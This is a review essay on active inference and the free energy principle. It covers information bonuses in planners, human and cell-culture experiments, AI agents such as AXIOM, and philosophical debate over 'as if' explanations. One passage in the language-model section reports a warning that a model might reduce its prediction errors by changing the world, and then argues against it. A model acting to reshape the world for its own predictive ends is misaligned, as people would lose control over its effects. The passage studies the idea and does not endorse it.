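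The assumptions are strong, and Wei calls some of them conservative. The proof assumes that every action provides at least 2 nats of information, which is more than is needed to identify one of seven equally likely possibilities. The cue at the doors provides 0.69 nats. The proof also assumes that the bonus does not make the planner worse on a separate measure of its distance from the optimal planner. Finally, it requires preferences sharp enough that an observation adds more to expected reward than it takes away from future learning.

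Sophisticated inference already accounts for how observations will improve later choices, which the simpler planner fails to do. An information bonus compensates for that defect in the simpler planner, but in sophisticated inference it counts part of the observations' benefit twice. Wei shows that the sophisticated agent then maximises reward plus 1/β times the information gain, so unless its preferences are sharp, it may seek information at the expense of reward.

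Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, are more optimistic. They prove that the recursive scheme is equivalent to ordinary planning with an extra reward for information, as long as gathering information leaves the hidden state unchanged. A scan, for example, meets this condition, but a biopsy does not. They argue that because both reward terms are in nats, the weight on the extra reward is fixed at 1 and experimenters no longer have to tune it.

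Fixing the weight at 1 moves the tuning into the scale of the rewards, which is still a free choice and plays the same role as β. Cooper and Velasquez enter rewards directly instead of deriving them from a preference distribution. In one of their tests, a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. Nothing in the task determines that listening should count as a loss of one nat. If the experimenter halved all three numbers, a pure reward-seeker would behave exactly as before, while the active inference agent would behave as though it valued information twice as much relative to reward.

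Their experiments also show that no single weight on information is best. The table gives average rewards for planners that differ only in this weight. The heavier weight is 100 in the first two rows and 5 in the others.

| Problem | No bonus | Weight 1 | Heavier weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing one of four conditions | −2.37 | −1.50 | −3.63 |
| Inspecting four arms and pulling one | 5.65 | 6.27 | 3.78 |
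| Collecting good rocks, 4 rocks | 14.39 | 15.47 | 13.47 |
| Collecting good rocks, 8 rocks | 11.75 | 19.57 | 20.82 |
| Collecting good rocks, 11 rocks | 13.64 | 13.64 | 13.66 |
| Inspecting 8 components for faults | −17.85 | −20.60 | −22.82 |
| Inspecting 16 components for faults | −46.09 | −45.71 | −43.51 |

A weight of 1 is a sensible default here, and the agent earns the most reward with it in three of the seven rows. The tuning that chose a weight of 100 also tried a weight of 1, which gave more reward, so it evidently favoured accuracy over reward. This is partly why a weight of 1 compares well with the "tuned" weight. In another test, where a wrong answer lost only as much reward as a right one earned, a weight of 0.5 did best, and the agent with a weight of 1 gathered more information than was worthwhile.

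None of these results shows that a reward-seeker needs curiosity. The planners could search only two steps ahead for the arms and three for the diagnosis. Without a bonus, a planner that could search to the end of the problem would by definition earn the highest average reward. The bonus helps when the search is too short to reach the reward that a test makes possible. In the tiger problem, where the planners looked six steps ahead, the agents with and without the bonus both succeeded about 99.5% of the time.

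### Separating curiosity from contingency

Nuijten and de Vries (July 2026) tested the two ingredients separately in the Reactivity Maze, where visiting the cue reveals the goal but leaves the agent at a random spot. The reward is 1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and 0.33 for taking a safe exit. Every agent replanned after each real observation, looking three steps ahead. The agents differed in whether gaining information raised a plan's score and in whether later actions in a plan could depend on what happened earlier in it.

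| Planner | Rewards information | Later actions can adapt | Visited the cue | Reached the correct goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy with preferences | No | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| The same, corrected for luck | No | Yes | 0% | 44% |
| Fixed sequences, expected free energy | Yes | No | 55% | 12% |
| Epistemic priors, actions independent of states | Yes | No | 100% | 1% |
| Epistemic priors, actions dependent on states | Yes | Yes | 100% | 98% |
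| Sophisticated inference | Yes | Yes | 100% | 95% |

The agent in the fourth row always consulted the cue and almost never reached the goal. It sought the information, but its plans could not use it, and replanning after seeing the cue did not make up for this. The fifth row shows that an agent can plan contingently without searching a tree, provided its beliefs about future actions and future states stay linked.

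The planners in this test needed both ingredients to solve the maze reliably. But a plan that goes through the cue earns close to 1 on average, while the safe exit earns 0.33, so the reward alone is reason enough to visit the cue. The two planners without an information bonus missed this because they planned as though they would know the goal without visiting the cue. A reward-seeker that planned each later action using only what it would have observed by then would go to the cue even without an information bonus.

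## Tests in people, cell cultures and artificial agents

An agent that seeks only reward will also consult a cue if it plans well, so consulting a cue does not prove that an agent values information for its own sake. To test expected free energy as a rule for choosing actions, experimenters need to compare an agent that uses it with one that learns in the same way, has the same model of its world and plans equally far ahead, but scores actions differently. Few experiments come close to meeting these conditions.

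Comparisons with reinforcement learning also depend on how the reinforcement learner explores, because one with a good exploration method is much harder to outperform than one without. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* describes reinforcement learning as having no built-in mechanism for exploration, so programmers have to add one, for example by making the agent act at random now and then.

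### Slot machines

*An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (Marković, Stojić and colleagues, 2021) reports a simulation that held the learning fixed. The agents chose among slot machines, or "arms", whose chances of paying out were unknown to them. One arm had a more than 50% chance of paying out, and each of the others had a 50% chance. In the stationary version, the best arm never changed. In the switching version, there was a 0.5% to 4% chance each round that a different arm became the best.

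All the agents updated their beliefs by the same rule, and both rivals had exploration built in. Bayesian upper confidence bound ranks the arms by an optimistic estimate of each payout, and its optimism grows as the game goes on. Optimistic Thompson sampling draws a random value from its belief about each arm, replaces any value below its average estimate with that estimate, and plays the arm with the highest result. The active inference agent used an approximation to expected free energy and played the arm with the highest value of

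2λμ + 1/(2ν)

where μ is the estimated probability of a payout, ν is the amount of evidence behind the estimate, counted in outcomes, and λ is the strength of the agent's preference for winning.

In the stationary game, active inference did better than the other algorithms at first but worse in the long run. With ten arms, its lead lasted for about 10,000 rounds. By then, some of the simulated agents had settled permanently on a wrong arm. Suppose λ is 0.1 and an agent knows from long experience that arm A pays out 60% of the time. Arm B really pays out 70%, but after some bad luck the agent estimates 50%. The first term of the formula favours A by 0.02. Once the agent has seen 25 outcomes for B, the bonus of 1/50 no longer exceeds this difference, and the agent will not try B again. Upper confidence bound would eventually return to B because the bonus it gives uncertain arms grows over time.

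In the switching game, surprising outcomes make the shared learning rule discount old evidence, which lowers ν and restores the bonus. When the best arm was 10 percentage points ahead of the others, active inference lost the least reward in every condition, though its advantage shrank as the task got harder. When the payouts changed to random values at each switch, its advantage was larger in the harder conditions. In the easiest condition with random payouts, which had ten arms and a 0.5% chance of a switch, upper confidence bound beat the agent that approximated expected free energy and tied with the one that used the exact value.

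This is good evidence that the action rule can explore efficiently in a changing world. But Marković and colleagues chose λ after seeing how performance depended on it, and the competing methods had no comparable setting to tune. They used 0.1 for the stationary game and 0.5 for the switching one, which correspond to preference distributions that assign winning a probability of 0.55 and 0.73 respectively. The aim in both games is to win as often as possible, so λ in effect controlled how much the agent explored, although in the theory it represents a preference.

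### People who plan

In *Active inference and the two-step task*, Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022) reanalysed the choices of 278 people from four published data sets. In this task, a player first picks one of two options. Each option usually leads to its own place, but with probability 0.3 it leads to the other option's place. At either place, the player picks again and may win money or, in one data set, avoid an electric shock. The chances of winning drift over time.

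Suppose a player's first choice leads to the place it rarely leads to, and the player wins there. A model-free learner, which repeats whatever has paid off, makes the same first choice again. A model-based learner knows that the other option leads to that place more often, so it switches. The study compares active inference with the standard account of the task, a hybrid of these two learners with no bonus for exploration. The table gives the estimated share of people whom active inference described better than the hybrid, under two criteria that penalise extra parameters to different degrees.

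| Data set | People | Lighter penalty (AIC) | Heavier penalty (BIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Spaceship | 21 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Online | 197 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Shock, two conditions | 36 | 0.50 and 0.41 | 0.66 and 0.65 |

Active inference won clearly in two data sets, with 45 people in total. The instructions in those experiments explained the task through a story, and the players made more use of the task's structure. For the other 233 people, the winner depends on the penalty.

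Even the clear wins are weak evidence about the action rule, because the models differed in several other ways. The active inference model learned whole probability distributions and gradually forgot them, while the hybrid kept a single estimate for each option. The active inference model also scored a first choice by adding the scores of both actions available afterwards, whereas the hybrid's model-based part used only the higher score. In the two data sets where active inference won, its advantage was largest among people who showed the most model-based planning (correlations of 0.71 and 0.63). Its advantage was more weakly correlated with the weight people gave to information (−0.35 and −0.45 with λ, where a low λ means more weight on information). Gijsen and colleagues conclude that probabilistic learning probably contributed to the better fit.

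About half of all participants had a λ low enough for information gain to affect their choices. In the Magic Carpet and Spaceship experiments, people tended to switch their first choice after reaching the usual place a few times, as if to check on the other one. The fitted model reproduced this only weakly, even for people with a low λ. Checking brought no extra reward. In the Magic Carpet experiment, people with a high λ earned 12% more than the others.

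### People who pay for a hint

In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), 25 people played a game in which they collected apples over 120 rounds. A safe path always gave six apples. A risky path gave between none and twelve, and tended to give more in some rounds and fewer in others. Before choosing a path, players could usually give a ranger one apple to find out which kind of round it was, and most did.

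Active inference fitted the choices better than a model-free and a model-based reward learner, even under the criterion with the heavier penalty for extra parameters. It had five free parameters, while the reward learners had two and three, and neither learner had a parameter for an exploration bonus. Three of the five were separate weights on preferred outcomes, information about hidden states and information about the model's probabilities. Expected free energy in its standard form gives all three the same weight, so the good fit does not support that part of the theory.

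Paying the ranger does not show curiosity, because once people had learned the payouts, the extra apples were reason enough to pay. The risky path gave 9.6 apples on average in a generous round and 2.4 in a stingy one, so its overall average was 6, the same as the safe path's. A player who knew this, paid one apple to learn the type of round and then took the better path would average (9.6 + 6)/2 − 1 = 6.8 apples, compared with 6 without paying. Better evidence for curiosity comes from early stingy rounds, in which people sometimes took the risky path even though they knew it was poor. Some still did so late in the experiment, which the model did not reproduce.

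The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Estimated activity in the frontal pole correlated with expected free energy while people decided whether to ask, and estimated activity in the middle frontal gyrus correlated with it while they chose a path. Both correlations remained significant after correction for the many regions and moments tested, and they were stronger than correlations with the value of preferred outcomes alone. However, expected free energy includes that value, so a correlation with the total does not show that the brain adds its terms together. Activity did not correlate reliably with how much people still had to learn about the payouts.

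An active inference model can fail to fit behaviour once a researcher has fixed its structure. *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles* reports that three such models all fitted poorly when the choices came from Q-learning, a standard model-free method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some set of priors can describe any behaviour as ideal Bayesian choice, in which case a good fit would mean little. They cite the complete class theorem, but the theorem is narrower than their claim.

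### People who wander

Curiosity driven by information gain should lead to different behaviour from other forms of curiosity in an environment that stays random however well a person knows it. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, created such an environment on a screen and analysed the choices of 57 people. It had 61 states, each shown as a picture, and people clicked on discs to move between them. A path of six states led to a goal. At one point on the path, a wrong turn led into a set of 50 states, where most moves took the person to another of the 50 at random.

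People had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the design made it almost certain that they would find only one. Those who had found the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep looking, and they spent longer in the random region than the others. Their searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some people who had found the 4-franc goal also went back to the random region.

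Afterwards, 30 of the 57 people correctly drew the whole path from the dead ends to the last state before the goal, so being lost does not fully explain their behaviour. Modirshanechi and colleagues found that a reward-learning model with a novelty bonus reproduced the behaviour well. Novelty here means how seldom a person has visited a state, which differs from the novelty term in expected free energy. An agent that seeks information about how the environment works would stop seeking out the random region once it had learned that the jumps were random.

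How strongly this result counts against expected free energy depends on how a modeller describes the jumps. Information gain about the model's probabilities fades with experience, as it did for the lever in the planning section, but information gain about hidden states need not. If the next state is hidden until its picture appears, a jump to one of 50 equally likely states yields ln 50, or 3.91 nats, however many times the person has already jumped. An agent that models the jumps this way could wander indefinitely. The result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that people are mainly motivated by learning about the environment, but weaker evidence against expected free energy as a whole.

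Eye movements may be better suited to studying a pure interest in information, since looking somewhere is rarely rewarding in itself. Gijsen and colleagues note that information-seeking models have been especially successful in describing vision. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (Goldwyn, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) presents two active inference agents that read bar charts. The axis tick marks tend to mislead the fast agent, while the slow agent tends to forget the height of the first bar as it measures the second. The agents predict where a reader will look and which mistakes will follow, but the researchers have not yet fitted them to data from people.

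### Neurons that played Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Brett Kagan, Andy Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connected living neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The researchers grew human or mouse cortical neurons on a grid of electrodes. Some electrodes stimulated the culture according to the ball's position, and activity recorded in other areas moved the paddle.

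The culture received no reward. After a hit, it got a brief, regular burst of stimulation on all the sensory electrodes at once, and after a miss it got four seconds of stimulation at random places and times. If neurons organise themselves to make their input predictable, the culture should come to hit the ball more often. In 20-minute sessions, rallies got longer after the first five minutes, but not in the control conditions, which included cultures that moved the paddle without any information about the ball. The improvement was modest, and rallies stayed short.

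The researchers also varied the feedback. Cultures did not improve in the same way when a pause without stimulation replaced both signals, or when the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued. The stimulation therefore seems to have mattered, but the experiment does not show that its unpredictability did, because the signal after a miss also lasted 40 times as long as the signal after a hit, at twice the voltage and a much lower frequency. Delivering the same pulses after every miss in a fixed, repeating pattern would separate predictability from these other differences.

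There is also a simpler explanation that involves no model of the game. Strong, irregular stimulation may disturb the connections between neurons, while a short, regular burst leaves them intact. Connections that happened to produce hits would then last longer than others. W. Ross Ashby's homeostat, a machine from the 1940s, similarly reached stable settings by changing its wiring at random whenever one of its variables went out of bounds.

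Published criticism has focused mainly on the word "sentience". In 2023, Fuat Balcı and many co-signatories replied in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* that the results did not justify such language. Kagan and colleagues had defined sentience as responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which is much weaker than the ordinary meaning. A later comparison found that cultures improved faster than three deep reinforcement learning algorithms when all had the same short playing time, but this result does not bear on whether neurons minimise free energy.

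Takuya Isomura and colleagues (2023) tested more detailed predictions in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*. They stimulated cultures of rat cortical neurons with mixtures of two hidden signals. With repetition, some neurons came to respond mainly to one signal and some mainly to the other, so the network had in effect separated the sources. The researchers derived a generative model from the early responses and used it to predict later changes in the connections. The connections changed broadly as predicted, in a direction that lowered variational free energy. The researchers treat the network's excitability as a prior belief about the sources, so they expected drugs that raised or lowered it to disrupt the separation, and the drugs did.

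The evidence from this experiment is its successful prediction of later changes from early data. Showing only that the cultures lowered a free energy would be weaker evidence, because many networks that adjust their connections lower some quantity that a theorist can rewrite as one. However, the cultures could not affect what stimulation they received, so the experiment supports an account of how neurons infer causes and learn about them, but does not test an account of action.

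### Machines with better world models

*AXIOM* (Conor Heins, Toon Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known comparison with modern reinforcement learning. Its agent played ten simple video games for 10,000 steps each, very little experience by the field's standards. It matched or beat two strong baselines: BBF, which learns the value of actions directly, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and trains inside it.

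AXIOM chooses its moves by expected reward and information gain, but it also starts with far more useful assumptions than the two baselines. It assumes that the screen shows separate objects, that these usually move in simple ways, and that interactions between them are brief. It adds new components to its model when it encounters something unfamiliar and merges redundant ones. The baselines have to learn from pixels that there are objects. A reward-seeking planner with AXIOM's world model might do as well, and the comparison with the baselines cannot rule this out.

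In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026) compared agents that differed in almost nothing except their world model. The agents had to visit four places in a maze in a fixed order (A, B, C, D, then A again), collecting a reward at each. The places changed in each of 40 blocks, but the cycle stayed the same. Rodents given the same task learned the cycle and then adapted quickly to new locations.

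The agents used the same model of the maze but represented the task differently. The schema-based agents learned the abstract cycle separately from the locations, so in a new block they only had to find out where A, B, C and D now were. After learning the cycle in a single block, they came close to the best possible performance in the other 39. Another kind of agent had to learn each arrangement as a separate cycle. When trained on 20 of the 40 arrangements, it performed poorly on the rest. When trained on all 40, it matched the schema-based agents on average but still failed to master three of the arrangements.

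In a harder version of the task, B was both the second and the fourth goal, so the agent had to remember where it had come from. The schema-based agent struggled with this until the researchers let its model hold two versions of the same goal. A better representation helped in both versions of the task. No agent in these tests used a different action rule to seek reward, so the results cannot show whether expected free energy made any difference.

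Van de Maele and colleagues also compare their agent with recordings from the rodent frontal cortex, where some cells track how far an animal has progressed towards its next goal, whichever goal that is. The agent has a similar signal, as it scores each location by its distance from the current goal. Any planner that tracks this distance would have such a signal, and the researchers say that progress reduces to distance in their simple model.

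Friston and colleagues tested the information terms directly in their work on artificial reasoning, using the puzzle with three coloured balls. Their agent now had to discover the rule. It started with 81 candidate rules, chose which balls to look at and which answers to try, and accepted a rule once the evidence for it was overwhelming. The researchers ran 64 games, then repeated them with parts of the information gain removed. The score was the number of correct answers minus incorrect ones.

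| Information gain included | Average score | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| States, probabilities and candidate rules | 150 | 19.4 trials |
| States only | 89.2 | 28.5 trials |
| None | 51 | No discovery in about half the games |

Removing only the information gain about candidate rules had a smaller effect. In the journal version, Friston and colleagues report that this change prevented discovery in two games. The complete agent also made one serious mistake, committing to a wrong rule after six trials.

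These results show that well-chosen experiments reveal a rule faster than random ones. They do not test whether adding information gain to preferences is a good way to balance the two, because the agent never had to balance them while it was looking for the rule. It preferred correct answers to incorrect ones only after it had accepted a rule, so removing all the information gain left it acting at random during the search.

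Friston and colleagues did not run a reinforcement learner on the puzzle. They estimated that a learner able to see all three balls would have at least a 99% probability of meeting every combination of colours and responses within 500 trials. But 99% is the probability of meeting any particular one of the 108 combinations. The probability of meeting all of them is only about 36%, and raising it to 99% would take about 1,000 trials. This makes the active inference agent look even faster. However, the estimate assumes a learner that treats every combination as unrelated to the others, whereas the active inference agent began with a short list of rules that included the right one.

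In robotics, Corrado Pezzato and colleagues reported in 2025 that an active inference system outperformed existing methods on three long simulated household tasks, such as tidying a house. The system chose among skills and could recover when one failed. As with AXIOM, the advantage comes from the complete system. De Vries argued in March 2026 that active inference suits robots because its calculations can run in parallel and still give a usable answer if time or power runs short. De Vries illustrates this with a robot football team and acknowledges that the paper contains no benchmark comparisons.

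### Language models

*Predictive Minds* (Jan Kulveit, Clem von Stengel and Roman Leventov, 2023) examines how far large language models fit active inference. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of a text, which lowers its average surprisal at human writing. Through this training, the model acquires something like a generative model of the world behind the text. Its output also affects the world, because people read it, act on it and publish it, and some of the results end up in later training data. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that language models fit active inference except that they lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects of the action. They expected developers to close this loop soon, and warned that a model might then begin to reduce its prediction errors by changing the world.

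Language models that work as agents can now observe the results of their actions, for example by running a program, reading the error message and trying again. However, this does not give them a reason to make those results predictable. During the first stage of training, the text is fixed, so a model can lower its surprisal only by predicting better. Even if an earlier version of the model wrote some of the text, training does not reward that version for having made it easy to predict. A model would acquire a drive to make the world predictable only if training penalised actions for the prediction errors they caused, or if selection between models had the same effect.

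Developers usually shape a model's choices in a later stage, using rewards for good answers. A common method closely resembles the KL control of the previous section, with the original model in the role of uncontrolled behaviour and a number β that sets the size of the penalty for departing from it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this amounts to variational inference. The best possible result gives each answer a probability proportional to

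original probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the original model gives a careless answer with probability 0.9 and a careful one with probability 0.1, and the careful answer earns 3 more units of reward. If β is 1, the tuned model gives the careful answer with probability 0.69. Tuning minimises a variational free energy, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

A tuned language model is less like an agent that minimises expected free energy, because the formula used to tune it has no separate term for information gain. The model may still learn to search for facts before it answers, if searching led to better-rewarded answers during tuning. It would then search for the same reason that a reward-seeker consults the cue.

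## Whether an "as if" description explains goal-directed behaviour

If every persisting thing minimises free energy, then learning that a cat does so tells us only that the cat persists. The difference between a hunting cat and the stone it sits on would need another explanation. Supporters of the free energy principle can accept this argument and still value the principle, because a principle that applies to everything can be a useful tool. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the free energy principle is useful.

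### A theorem that nobody has to mention

Steven Byrnes, in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain, down to the brainstem circuit that regulates the heart. Byrnes doesn't object to the falsifiable idea that the cortex predicts its inputs and learns from its errors, perhaps by something like variational inference. The principle follows from premises such as "this thing maintains its bodily integrity", so anyone can reason directly from those premises without the principle. As a quick check on claims that the principle implies some behaviour, Byrnes suggests thinking of a very simple thing that meets the premises but doesn't behave that way.

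The free energy principle is a theorem, which is not a defect in itself. Noether's theorem, which links each symmetry of the laws of physics to a conserved quantity, is also true by proof. A physicist who tries to show without it that an isolated molecule keeps its angular momentum will more or less prove the theorem along the way. By contrast, Byrnes has not yet found a claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it.

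In active inference terms, a thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if two thermostats share one heater, wired to come on either only when both call for heat or when at least one does. Suppose they are in the same room, set to 19 and 21 degrees. Treating them as switches shows that the heater will come on below 19 in the first case and below 21 in the second. A modeller who gave the system two equally strong priors, at 19 and 21, would get 20, which is wrong in both cases. Adding the wiring to the model would fix this, but the modeller would probably work out the answer from the wiring first.

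In the discussion of the post, a reader objected that similar complaints would count against Hamiltonian mechanics, a general formulation of physics that covers both atoms and stars. Byrnes replied that people who try to avoid Hamiltonian mechanics keep running into it when they solve practical problems. Hamiltonian mechanics also doesn't imply that stars burn hydrogen, a separate fact that could have been otherwise. Byrnes thinks it is similarly mistaken to say that an agent learns a model of its environment "in order to minimize free energy", because the principle would still apply to an organism in a perfectly uniform environment, which might never learn anything.

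This objection holds against attempts to derive learning or planning from the free-energy principle alone, but it is much weaker against active inference models, which specify what an agent learns and how.

### The published reply

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (March 2023) answers Byrnes's post section by section. It cites DishBrain, the neurons that played Pong, as a finding that is hard to explain without the principle. But the previous section gave a simpler explanation that doesn't use the principle.

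The reply is more persuasive about systems that nobody designed. An engineer can reason about a thermostat from its wiring, but nobody can do this with a brain or a trained neural network. A general vocabulary for beliefs, goals and agency might help here, for example when discussing future AI systems whose architecture is still unknown. This is a reason to want a general theory of agency, but it doesn't show that free energy provides a good one.

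The two sides also disagree about a lizard that moves between warm and cool places. Byrnes supposes, for the sake of argument, that its brain runs a reinforcement learning algorithm, and finds it confusing to say that the lizard "predicts" a constant temperature. The reply argues that scientists should find out which algorithm best predicts the lizard's behaviour. That is sound advice for real lizards, but in Byrnes's example the algorithm is already known. The reply adds that active inference is more general because it includes reward-seeking as a limiting case, but taking that limit removes most of what distinguishes active inference, as shown in the section on rewards.

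Byrnes also argues that perception and action need different algorithms, because the brain finds out what it should have predicted when a prediction fails, but not which action would have worked when an action fails. The reply is that a brain combines both processes and that it is worth modelling them together as well as separately. The active inference models largely support Byrnes's argument. The planners use one quantity to update beliefs and another to choose actions, and the reflex models avoid the difficulty only because the direction in which each muscle moves the sensory reading is already built into the body.

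On planning, the reply concedes that in the path-based version of the principle, internal states encode beliefs about what is happening outside over the same period, not about the future. It therefore treats preferences and the drive to pursue them as additional assumptions of active inference, not as consequences of the principle. It also calls active inference "doomed" as a fully general theory, arguing that most cognitive systems cannot combine all their beliefs into one coherent probability distribution. It compares active inference to Newtonian mechanics, which is also false in general but still useful.

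### What a failed experiment would refute

Friston and colleagues treat the free-energy principle as unfalsifiable mathematics, like the principle of least action, and each specific generative model as a testable theory. They ask whether the principle is useful in itself and answer "probably no". In a footnote, they suggest Noether's theorem as a better analogy than least action. Byrnes also compares the principle to Noether's theorem.

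The comparison with least action leaves out how much that principle depends on the Lagrangian, the formula physicists use to calculate a quantity called the action for a whole path. Beren Millidge (2020), in *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle*, illustrates this with an invented "Principle of Prime Action", according to which every particle moves so as to make its action a prime number. No observation could refute this principle, because for any path someone can devise a Lagrangian that gives a prime. Least action is better because the Lagrangians it needs are generally simple. For a thrown ball, the Lagrangian is kinetic energy minus potential energy, and the same formula works for other thrown balls.

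By this standard, the free energy principle would be worth using if short, reusable generative models described many kinds of behaviour. The evidence so far is mixed. The equations behind the handwriting arm are compact and can produce other sequences of movement, but the modellers had to set many details by hand. In the planning models, researchers choose new states and preferences for each task.

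Part of the confusion is over what kind of claim is being tested. Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, point out that people have called the principle "a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law, and an imperative". It helps to separate three kinds of claim:

- A mathematical claim concerns defined objects, such as the equation that links the surprisal of a noise-free particle's path to its expected free energy. A proof settles it.
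- An empirical claim concerns a particular real system, such as a culture of rat neurons whose connections change in a predicted direction. An experiment can settle it.
- A general claim concerns a wide class of real systems, for example that every organism minimises free energy. It needs evidence that the whole class meets the assumptions of the proof, or else successful predictions from across the class.

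People often treat support for one of these claims as support for another. A proof about systems with Markov blankets supports a general claim about organisms only if organisms have suitable blankets, and Pearson's results with chemical spots suggest that we can't assume they do. A robot's success at tidying a house supports its design, but doesn't show that the designer's principle holds for cells.

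Supporters of the free-energy principle can count a successful active inference model as evidence for the principle, yet blame the generative model when one fails. But if a failure leaves their confidence in the principle unchanged, a success must leave it unchanged too. Suppose someone is 60% confident in a general claim and would remain so after a failed experiment. Their expected confidence after the experiment must equal their present confidence, so a successful result cannot raise it above 60%.

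*The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* (2025) calls the free-energy principle fundamentally unscientific. It accuses supporters of offering no mechanisms and of repackaging ordinary feedback control as active inference. The charge of repackaging fits the thermostat, but the charge of offering no mechanisms doesn't fit active inference as a whole. Brown and colleagues' account of self-touch proposed a mechanism specific enough to test, and Kilteni and Ehrsson's measurements counted against it.

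### How literally to take "as if"

*The Physics of 'As If'* is Friston's reply to *The Idealized Mind* (2025), a book by the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff. Kirchhoff writes in his introduction that models of the mind, like physicists' models of frictionless planes, contain terms with no counterpart in reality. In his view, the brain does not literally compute, and neurons do not literally send messages. He nevertheless defends scientific realism, the view that science can reasonably aim at true or approximately true descriptions.

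Friston replies that "as if" marks an exact mathematical equivalence. He argues that, at the scale of whole populations of neurons, the brain's dynamics can be described exactly as inference under a generative model, just as an astronomer can treat the Moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity and ignore the craters that would matter for a landing. Theorists introduce approximations when they simplify further. Three standard approximations turn the general scheme into predictive coding, a theory in which the brain passes on only its prediction errors.

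In *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff accepts the equivalence but says it is exact only under idealised conditions. Even the Moon's orbit matches the simple description exactly only in a theoretical vacuum. Kirchhoff compares the principle to Galileo's law of equal heights, under which a ball released on one side of a U-shaped track climbs to the same height on the other side, whatever the track's shape. Real balls fall short because of friction and air resistance.

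Idealised laws can still be tested. *Author's Reply to Zoe Drayson* explains that an idealisation can serve as the "if" part of a conditional with measurable consequences. A ball released at 100 cm should reach 90 cm if it loses a tenth of its energy on the way and 99 cm if it loses a hundredth, so an experimenter can polish the track to reduce the loss and see whether the height approaches 100 cm. Testing the free energy principle requires similar measures of how far a real system is from the ideal. One such measure would be how much the inside and outside of the system still depend on each other once the state of the blanket is known.

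Some philosophers conclude from the models' idealisations that they are only tools. Van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled*, argues for treating them as instruments of scientists, not of the organisms they model. Kirchhoff (2025) calls it a "literalist fallacy" to infer that a model is only a tool just because its terms don't map literally onto the world. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reject the charge that people who use the free-energy principle confuse their models with the systems they describe.

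Kirchhoff is right that idealisation alone doesn't settle the matter, but there is a more specific reason for caution. In the temperature example, one animal had a sensor precision of 1 and a prior precision of 9, and another had these the other way round. At 35 degrees, one believed that its temperature was 36.8 and the other that it was 35.2, yet both began to warm at a rate of 1.8. If their beliefs settle much faster than their actions, both follow the same rule at every temperature:

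da/dt = 0.9 × (37 − s)

Observing how animals warm themselves cannot show which belief is the real one, and the rule includes no belief. To say that an animal really believes it is at 36.8 degrees, a researcher would have to find something inside the animal that carries this value and affects its behaviour.

Wolfgang Stegemann raises a related problem in a comment on Kirchhoff's introduction. Physicists know what friction is, so they know what they are setting to zero, but it is much less clear what a neural "representation" would be in the unidealised case. Even a realist about Galileo's law doesn't think the ball is trying to regain its height, so an exact description of a system's motion can leave open whether the system has a goal.

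### Four systems and three tests

In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) cite two conditions for goal-directed behaviour from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. A goal-directed system persists in its course towards the goal, and it adapts when circumstances change. In practice, such a system reaches the same end from different starting points and finds another route when something blocks the usual one.

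A more demanding test is to change what the agent believes and what it values, one at a time. Animal psychologists do this with rats that have learned to press a lever for food. They make the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness away from the lever, and then offer the lever again without delivering food. A rat that was pressing to get the food presses less. After very long training, rats may keep pressing, which psychologists interpret as habit.

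A damped pendulum comes to rest at the lowest point from almost any start. If a peg blocks its path, it rests against the peg.

A thermostat brings a room to 20 degrees from 10 or from 15, and runs the heater for longer if someone opens a window. If the heater breaks, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat and does nothing else. It fails the test of separate changes, even if we treat the dial setting as its value and the sensor reading as its belief. Turning the dial up by two degrees has exactly the same effect on the heater as cooling the sensor by two degrees, because only the difference between the setting and the reading matters. We therefore can't tell from the thermostat's behaviour whether the belief or the value has changed.

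The gut bacterium *E. coli* does better. It swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random direction, and it tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising. This brings it to sugar from many starting points, and the random turns can get it around a small obstacle. However, it also swims towards some indigestible chemicals that resemble food, and it doesn't learn to seek something else when they fail to nourish it.

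The planner at the two doors passes all three tests. The table shows its choices in the original example and two variations. In one, it learns that the cue is right only 80% of the time. In the other, it has eaten and now prefers all five observations equally.

| Situation | Open the left door | Look at the cue | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Changed belief: less reliable cue | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
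| Changed value: no preference for food | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A less reliable cue makes the planner look less often and try the door more. Removing its preferences among outcomes has the opposite effect, because the options then differ only in how much information they provide. These two changes can be made separately because the planner's preference distribution is separate from its model of the world, as in any planner that represents rewards and beliefs separately. The thermostat has no equivalent pair of changes.

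### Looking ahead as the mark of an agent

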